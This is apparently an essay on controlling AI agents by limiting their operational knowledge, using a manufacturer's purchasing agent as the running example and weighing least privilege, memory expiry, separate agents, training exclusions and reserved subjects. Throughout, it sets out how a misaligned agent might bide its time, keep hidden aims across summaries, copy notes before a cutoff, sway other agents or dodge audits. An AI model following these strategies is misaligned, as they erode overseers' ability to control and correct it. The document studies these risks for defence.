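The results in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) are the most awkward for anyone who judges an agent by its work, because a manager who looked only at the finished product would not have known that the agent had lost some of its rules. The researchers gave stronger models much longer jobs, including rebuilding a piece of software under three rules against cheating. On average, about one of the three rules was missing after the first summary and about two after the tenth. Yet for the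 models that could hold the most text, more frequent summaries barely affected how well they did the job. In real sessions between programmers and agents, summaries dropped instructions about how to work, or what to leave alone, about six times as often as instructions about what to build.

Mint suggests setting aside some of the agent's original tasks and grading it on them repeatedly. This would catch an agent that was getting worse at its job, but it would show that the agent had lost a rule only if the tasks gave it a chance to break that rule.

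Experience can also weaken the safety norms. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) gave a coding agent strategies distilled from its earlier work. Its refusals of harmful requests fell by 45%, and the share of such requests that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025) found that models that started out aligned drifted away from their training when rule-breaking was repeatedly rewarded, and that the habit could spread from one agent to others. Redwood Research worries about a more serious version, in which one instance picks up an ambitious aim during a difficult task and passes it on through shared memory. The aim might need to arise only once, so tests at the start of deployment could miss it.

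That last possibility is still speculation. The experiments mostly show agents becoming careless or forgetful, which is very different from plotting. Careless agents don't hide their mistakes on purpose, so people who check for rule violations should find plenty. But Kapoor and Narayanan rely on an agent's good record in lesser jobs, and that record is weaker evidence if the agent has changed since earning it.

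Forgetting might also cause trouble for an agent that is waiting to act. If its plan existed only in its context window, the plan would have to survive thousands of summaries written to keep the work going, and these tend to drop standing instructions like "do nothing until year ten". The agent could write the plan in its notes, but staff can read those. Chen's results suggest that what training puts into the weights lasts much better. A patient system would therefore probably have to carry its aims in its weights and work out again, in each new task, that the time to act had not yet come.

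## Limiting the operational knowledge that agents accumulate

A manufacturer can't inspect its purchasing agent's aims, but it can limit what the agent learns about the company. There are five main ways to do this: giving the agent only the data each task needs, deleting its memory after a set time, using separate agents for separate departments or clients, keeping its work data out of model training, and reserving certain subjects for people.

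Security staff and privacy lawyers developed most of these limits for other purposes, such as stopping thieves and protecting customers. Unlike a thief, a purchasing agent is supposed to know a good deal, so any limit on its knowledge also hampers an agent that may be honest.

### Opening only the data a task needs

*Least privilege* is the security rule that a worker or program gets only the access its task needs. Under this rule, the purchasing agent could open supplier records, stock levels and its own orders, but not the payroll, the board's minutes or the security team's email. It would still learn how purchasing works and whatever colleagues happened to mention in their messages.

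The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which cyber-security agencies from five countries wrote together, also uses a purchasing agent as an example. For convenience, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at installation. Other agents come to trust its output. An intruder then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, gains all of the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts because the actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent.

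A misaligned agent would have the same access without breaking into anything. The agencies recommend the narrowest possible permissions, credentials that expire when the job ends, and a fresh check of every request.

However, it is hard to know in advance what an agent will need. In the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public how to set least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. For instance, when a shipment of castings is late, the purchasing agent needs the sister plant's stock records, which it had no reason to see the day before. The manufacturer could leave those records open just in case, or make the agent ask a person each time. Asking gives tighter control, but people who get many requests soon stop reading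 them, as Lee did with his coding agent.

Booth and colleagues also asked how to judge the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined. Delivery times, shift rotas and invoices may each be harmless, but together they could show which nights the plant has hardly any staff and which manager approves anything after six o'clock. A rule applied to each file separately would allow all of them.

According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST received more than 600 responses and published ten principles in October 2026. Under these principles, agents' access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet all ten.

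An agent can keep what it learns from temporary access. If it reads the sister plant's records on Monday and takes notes, revoking its access on Tuesday makes little difference.

Intelligence services have long had a similar rule, called need to know, under which a security clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to read a secret. Their experience shows that sharing too little and sharing too much can both cause harm. In 2000 the CIA learned that a man with links to al-Qaeda had a US visa and that one of his associates had flown to Los Angeles, but the FBI didn't start looking for the two until late August 2001. Both took part in the attacks of September 11. The commission that investigated the attacks recommended a culture of sharing instead, and American agencies opened up more of their networks. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 diplomatic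 cables from one of these networks.

A need-to-know rule would have limited what Manning could take. But such a rule depends on somebody deciding beforehand who needs which facts, and sometimes nobody can tell that two facts are related until one person has seen both.

### Deleting memory after a set time

Software can date each of the agent's notes and delete it after a set period, such as three months. The agent loses its long history of the company, but it soon relearns the facts it uses every week.

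Suppose, for illustration, that the agent regularly uses 200 local facts and that each takes half an hour of somebody's time to explain again. If notes expire after T months, the explaining takes

200 × 0.5 / T

hours a month, or about 33 hours if T is three and about 8 if T is twelve. The company would get less protection for this time than it might expect, because the agent would still know most of the 200 facts at any given moment. Expiry mainly removes facts that rarely come up, such as how the company responded to a cyberattack two years ago. A misaligned agent might find these especially useful, but an honest one would also miss them badly during the next cyberattack.

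Restarting a note's expiry period each time the agent uses it would remove most of the need for explanations, but it would also let the agent keep any note forever by opening it every few weeks.

Expiry could also make waiting less attractive to a misaligned agent. With a 10% chance of success now and a 10% chance of losing its opportunity within a year, an agent that cares only about a successful takeover would wait the year only if waiting raised its chance of success above about 11%. If deletion kept a year's learning from raising its chance that far, the agent would have to act early, while it knew little, or look further ahead than a year.

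The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, shows how such a rule might work. Companies may collect only the personal data they need for a stated purpose (*data minimisation*) and may keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (*storage limitation*). The law sets no general time limit, so it can apply to organisations as different as a hospital and a shoe shop. But a company can argue that it needs almost any data, especially for an agent with a broad job. The law also covers only information about identifiable people, so it would cover a note about the deputy's habits but not one about how much spare stock the sister plant usually has.

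Companies also have to build systems that can delete data. In 2019 Berlin's data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen €14.5 million for storing tenants' data in an archive that couldn't delete records the company no longer needed. The company contested the fine in court for years. The manufacturer has to keep many of its old emails and payment logs for its auditors and the tax office, so when it deletes the agent's notes, it would also need to block the agent's access to those records.

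The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise operators to monitor how agents use their memory, but they don't limit how long agents may keep memories. Mint suggests storing an agent's mandate outside its memory and having the mandate override the memory when the two conflict. If an agent drifted too far, its replacement would inherit the mandate and the lessons from repeated tests. The manufacturer could then clear the agent's notes without losing the spending limit, which is almost the reverse of what happened in Chen's experiments.

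American regulators have long advised banks to keep employees in sensitive posts away from work for two consecutive weeks a year. Many frauds need daily attention, so they tend to be discovered when somebody else does the job. The leave exposes the work to a colleague, though it doesn't reduce what the employee knows. An AI purchasing agent could likewise be taken off the job for a time while people, or another developer's model, place the orders. A fresh instance of the same model would be a poor substitute because it might share the agent's aims and continue any misconduct.

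Moving staff between posts can also backfire. Jérôme Kerviel's hidden trades cost the French bank Société Générale about €4.9 billion in 2008. He had previously worked in the departments that process and check trades, and what he learned there helped him get round the checks. A company that moved one agent through purchasing, finance and audit, and let it keep its notes, would give it the same kind of inside knowledge. A bank can't erase what an employee remembers, but the company could delete the agent's notes at each move.

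### Separate agents for separate departments

The manufacturer could use separate agents for purchasing, finance and security, each with its own notes. A firm that supplies agents could likewise use a separate agent for each client. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend separate agents for different functions, with strict controls on what passes between them. Separation can also prevent ordinary mistakes. Mint gives the example of an agent that starts applying one client's rule to another client.

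Some facts would still pass between the agents. If the finance agent explains why it has refused a payment, the purchasing agent learns something about finance. And if both agents run on the same model, separating their notes would not give them different aims, so they could still join the kind of revolt that Christiano describes.

Giving each person a separate agent can reduce performance. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five leading models in 77 scenarios across four settings, comparing a single agent that served several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. The single agent did better on average in each of the four settings.

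In one of them, between four and sixteen researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result as a single agent, 30% as a team that could exchange messages and 7% as a team that couldn't. Agents in bigger teams often did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

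A simulated clinic gives some idea of how much of the loss came from missing knowledge. Each urgent patient had an agent, and fitting the patient in meant moving somebody else's appointment. When patients gave all the important facts in one call, GPT-5.6-sol's team succeeded 93% of the time and the single agent 97%. When the facts arrived over several calls, leaving the team's knowledge scattered, the team's success rate fell to 57%, while the single agent's fell only to 93%.

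By contrast, in 80% of the cases with scattered facts where Opus 5's team missed a patient, one of its agents had all the facts by the end, but the patient still had no appointment in time. Better instructions, such as always booking before ending the call, raised the team's success rate across both kinds of scenario from about 71% to 95%. The single agent succeeded in 84% without those instructions.

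Agents can coordinate without pooling everything they know. When four agents tried to get software fixes into a release before a deadline, teams with a lead agent and the release manager's order of priority achieved 97% of the best result, compared with 92–93% for the single agent. Opus 5's team did about as well with the order of priority but no lead. Doing without a lead could help limit what any one agent knows, because a lead that directs everyone else's work would probably learn a good deal about all of it.

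The manufacturer's purchasing and finance agents might therefore manage with a shared list of urgent payments, without reading each other's email. The comparison is imperfect, because the agents that Paliskara and colleagues tested served people with different goals, while departments of one company in theory share a goal. (Anyone who has sat through a budget meeting may doubt how big that difference is.)

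### Keeping work data out of retraining

If nobody trains a model on the purchasing agent's work, facts about the manufacturer stay out of the weights, and copies of the model in other companies never receive them. This is the easiest limit to adopt, since the large developers already promise not to train on business customers' data by default. The drawback is that it would reduce the shared learning that Patel wants. General skill at handling suppliers would spread more slowly, as would the particulars that could help a misaligned copy.

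In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models stay ignorant of knowledge that is missing from their weights. They aimed to train models without certain knowledge of biology, a stand-in for knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained at least two terms from a list, a little over 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. They then trained models from scratch on the rest.

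The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated tests but much worse on the targeted biology. O'Brien and colleagues also tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. The models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with earlier safeguards.

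The researchers also wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. A filtered model answered them well when given the relevant summary, even though it had never learned the subject.

A purchasing agent has to read supplier emails, orders and contracts to do its job. Keeping them out of its training does little to restrict what it knows at work, because it can still read them in its context. The limit matters more if the manufacturer suspects a defection and cuts off the agent's access to company records and its own notes in time. An agent that relied on those files would then have only what is in its current context, while an agent with the same knowledge in its weights would keep it. However, a misaligned agent could foresee this and copy its notes elsewhere first.

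Another technique in the study, *circuit breaking*, scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. It stopped models from using the biology even when they were given the text, but all the defences failed when models were trained further and also had access to the text. Circuit breaking might suit a subject that a purchasing agent never needs, such as the company's security procedures, but applying it to purchasing would make the agent useless.

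Filtering is also easier for biology than for knowledge about how an office works. Papers about dangerous viruses contain distinctive words such as "pathogen", but an email revealing that the finance director trusts a deputy named Sam might contain only "fine by me, ask Sam". No list of words would pick out the sensitive part of the manufacturer's work data, so the manufacturer would have to exclude all of it.

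O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology, but this often increased what the filtered models knew instead of reducing it. A company should therefore probably not rely on filling its files with decoys to protect itself, and the decoys would also confuse its staff.

The study suggests a practical compromise. A developer could leave sensitive knowledge out of the weights and keep it in a database opened only for trusted users. Similarly, the manufacturer could give the agent access to its supplier history for a particular negotiation and remove that access afterwards. The agent would be well informed while it negotiated, and the company could decide next time whether to grant access again.

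### Subjects reserved for people

Some information has little to do with ordinary work but would greatly help a misaligned agent. A ministry's emergency command procedures, for example, set out who takes charge if the minister is unreachable, how officials would confirm an order without email, and which systems they would shut down first. A government could keep these procedures on paper and leave AI systems out of emergency planning and exercises.

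The agent could still infer some of the plan. If the ministry's purchasing agent orders radios for twelve particular officials and a generator for a disused office, it can probably guess who would take charge and where. People also leak information, and eventually someone in a hurry will paste the plan into a chatbot to improve the wording.

The drawback is that people have to make these plans without AI help, which may make the plans worse. Officials might have to coordinate a real emergency by telephone when AI agents elsewhere in the same ministry could have done it in seconds. This seems acceptable for a short list of subjects, but the drawback would become serious if officials kept adding to the list.

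An AI company's methods for testing its models for misalignment would be an obvious thing to keep from its agents. The company could keep a few tests from them by having only people design, run and mark those tests. Keeping all the testing from them would be harder. Anthropic already uses Claude for some of this work, which would go much more slowly without any AI help.

The manufacturer could reserve the procedure for switching the agent off and the plan for auditing its orders. Some of the audit plan could be random, so that nobody knows it in advance. If auditors check 5% of orders at random and the agent places 50 dishonest ones, the chance that they check none of the 50 is

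0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 8%

and years of experience would not help the agent guess which orders to avoid. But a single large fraud would have a 95% chance of getting through, so the auditors should also check every large order.

### All five limits on one agent

The manufacturer could apply all five limits to the purchasing agent at once:

| Limit | How the company might apply it | What the agent would still know | Main cost |
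|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Open supplier, stock and order records, and anything else only on request | Whatever is in those records and its own email | Delays when something unusual happens |
| Expiry of memory | Delete notes after six months and close older orders to the agent | Whatever it has learned or relearned since | Staff explain things again, and old disputes catch the agent out |
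| Separate agents | Give the finance and security agents their own notes | What those agents tell it | Late or conflicting decisions |
| No retraining on work data | Refuse the developer permission, and train no model in-house | Everything in its notes and open records | The underlying model gains no skill from the work |
| Reserved subjects | Keep the audit plan and shutdown procedure among a few people | What it can infer from visible preparations | People do this work without AI help |

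None of the five limits would keep the agent from knowing about the deputy in finance for long. Least privilege doesn't apply, because the deputy answers the agent's emails, and if the note about the deputy expires, the agent will relearn what it said after one unanswered payment request. The limits would mostly withhold knowledge from outside purchasing, such as how the finance department detects fraud and how security staff would respond to a revolt. This is roughly the knowledge that ordinary work teaches least, and the limits could help keep it that way.

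### Limiting knowledge, authority or aims

A good reason to limit agents' knowledge is that people can't easily take it back. The manufacturer can cancel an agent's right to approve payments in a minute, but it may never track down every copy of what the agent has learned. Authority, unlike knowledge, also depends on other people's cooperation. Once the agent has openly turned against the company, the bank will stop honouring the payments it approves, but the agent will still know where the backups are, and they probably won't be moved that day. Some of its other knowledge will go out of date as people start treating it as an enemy.

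Those who would rather limit agents' authority reply that agents need context to be useful. An agent that doesn't know about the deputy sends payment requests to the wrong person, and one that doesn't know a supplier's history pays too much. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn about access, but they also recommend giving agents relevant background information so that they make fewer errors. In August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised individuals against giving agents broad decision-making authority and recommended that a person review and approve the agents' actions. Kapoor and Narayanan also rely mainly on limits to authority, such as financial controls.

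A simple formula helps to show where the two sides differ. Let k be the share of the relevant facts that an agent knows and a the share of decisions it can make alone, both between 0 and 1. Let E be the yearly cost of the mistakes that a completely ignorant agent would make with full authority. Let H be the damage that a fully informed misaligned agent could do with full authority, and m the chance each year that the agent does it. If mistakes fall and damage rises in proportion to knowledge, the expected yearly loss is

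a × [E(1 − k) + mHk]

Reducing authority lowers both parts of the loss, but people then have to do more of the work, which the formula leaves out. Reducing knowledge lowers the damage but adds mistakes, so it is worthwhile only when mH exceeds E. Suppose ignorance would cost the manufacturer $400,000 a year (E), the possible damage (H) is $10 million and m is 1%. Then mH is $100,000, and the company should tell its agent everything relevant. If the possible damage is $100 million, mH is $1 million, and the company does better to keep the agent ignorant.

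These numbers are invented, and nobody knows m. Damage is also unlikely to rise in proportion to knowledge, because one fact about the shutdown procedure could matter more than a thousand facts about castings. This is a reason to withhold particular facts rather than keep the agent generally ignorant. The shutdown procedure is worth withholding because the agent can order castings without it. Withholding the supplier's delivery record would cause many mistakes and prevent very little damage.

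A company can also separate knowledge from authority. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest giving agents separate roles, including a "Reader" and an "Actuator". A reading agent could study ten years of supplier emails without being able to order anything, and recommend an order to a second agent that can place it but can't open the emails. But the second agent can't check the recommendation against the emails, so a misaligned reading agent might be able to control the orders just by writing persuasively. A person who knows the suppliers could check recommendations, but not thousands a day.

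Others think the main problem is the agent's aims, which neither kind of limit addresses. An aligned agent could know everything about the company without deliberately doing harm, while a misaligned one will look for a way round any limit and may be better at finding one than people are at closing it. The AI Futures Project takes a similar view, disputing that people can make AI safe by controlling it without aligning it. If that is right, limits on knowledge can only give people more time, which is still useful while tests for misalignment are unreliable. But a company that felt safe because its agent's notes expired every six months, and so paid less attention to the agent's aims, might end up worse off than one with no limits.

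### Competition against the limits

A manufacturer that deletes its agent's notes every six months may be competing with one that lets its agent remember everything. If the second gets better prices and fewer late deliveries, the first will be under pressure to extend the limit to a year and then drop it. Patel claims that new employees often take six months to pay for themselves, so an agent with a six-month memory might lose its experience at about the time it became worth having.

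The formula above also leaves out the harm a rogue purchasing agent could do to anyone other than the manufacturer. If thousands of agents in different companies defected together, most of the harm would fall on people outside any one company, so each company has too little reason to limit what its own agent knows.

Competition doesn't weaken every limit, however. Companies don't want their supplier terms to end up in a model that their rivals also use, so it is in their interest to keep work data out of retraining and to insist on separate agents for separate clients. A developer that offers tighter access controls may also win customers. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to a US government request for information widely agreed that security worries are a barrier to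 adopting AI agents. Memory expiry and separation between departments of the same company have less commercial support, because they make the agent less useful to the paying customer.

Rules that apply to all competitors can remove some of the disadvantage. A company that deletes old customer records under the GDPR loses little to its European competitors, because they have to delete theirs too. But no comparable rule requires companies to delete what their agents have learned about how the business operates, and NIST's guidance is voluntary and meant to help companies adopt agents faster.

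Governments face the same pressure. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, including the US National Security Agency, advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. But the US military, which the National Security Agency is part of, uses Claude to help select targets. That task is hard to describe as low-risk, though some of Claude's work on it may not count as the work of an agent.

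### Keeping people in practice

The manufacturer could also let the agent keep what it learns and make sure its own staff know enough to manage without it. To prevent Christiano's reversed knowledge gap, it could keep two buyers who handle some of the orders themselves and train their successors. A misaligned agent would still have all its knowledge, but the company could switch the agent off and still buy castings.

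Airlines face a similar problem with automation. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged them to have pilots fly by hand more often, because it worried that continuous use of automatic systems could erode the skill pilots need when something goes wrong. Pilots get little practice at flying by watching the autopilot, and a buyer who only approves the agent's orders may likewise slowly lose the ability to write them.

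The cost is fairly easy to estimate, since it is mostly the wages of people whose work an agent could do more cheaply. That also makes it easy for a finance director looking for savings to single out, especially after the agent has worked for several years without a serious mistake. The two buyers would look most wasteful when the company depended most on the agent.

Human buyers also make the other limits easier to maintain. They can explain the company's habits again when the agent's notes expire, carry information between departments that use separate agents, and handle the subjects reserved for humans.

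The manufacturer could test all this by suspending the agent for two weeks a year, as banks do with their staff, and letting the buyers run purchasing. This would reveal which jobs nobody remembers how to do and whether anything had depended on the agent in a way it shouldn't have. The company should not tell the agent the dates in advance, because it might put everything in unusually good order beforehand and make the test less informative.
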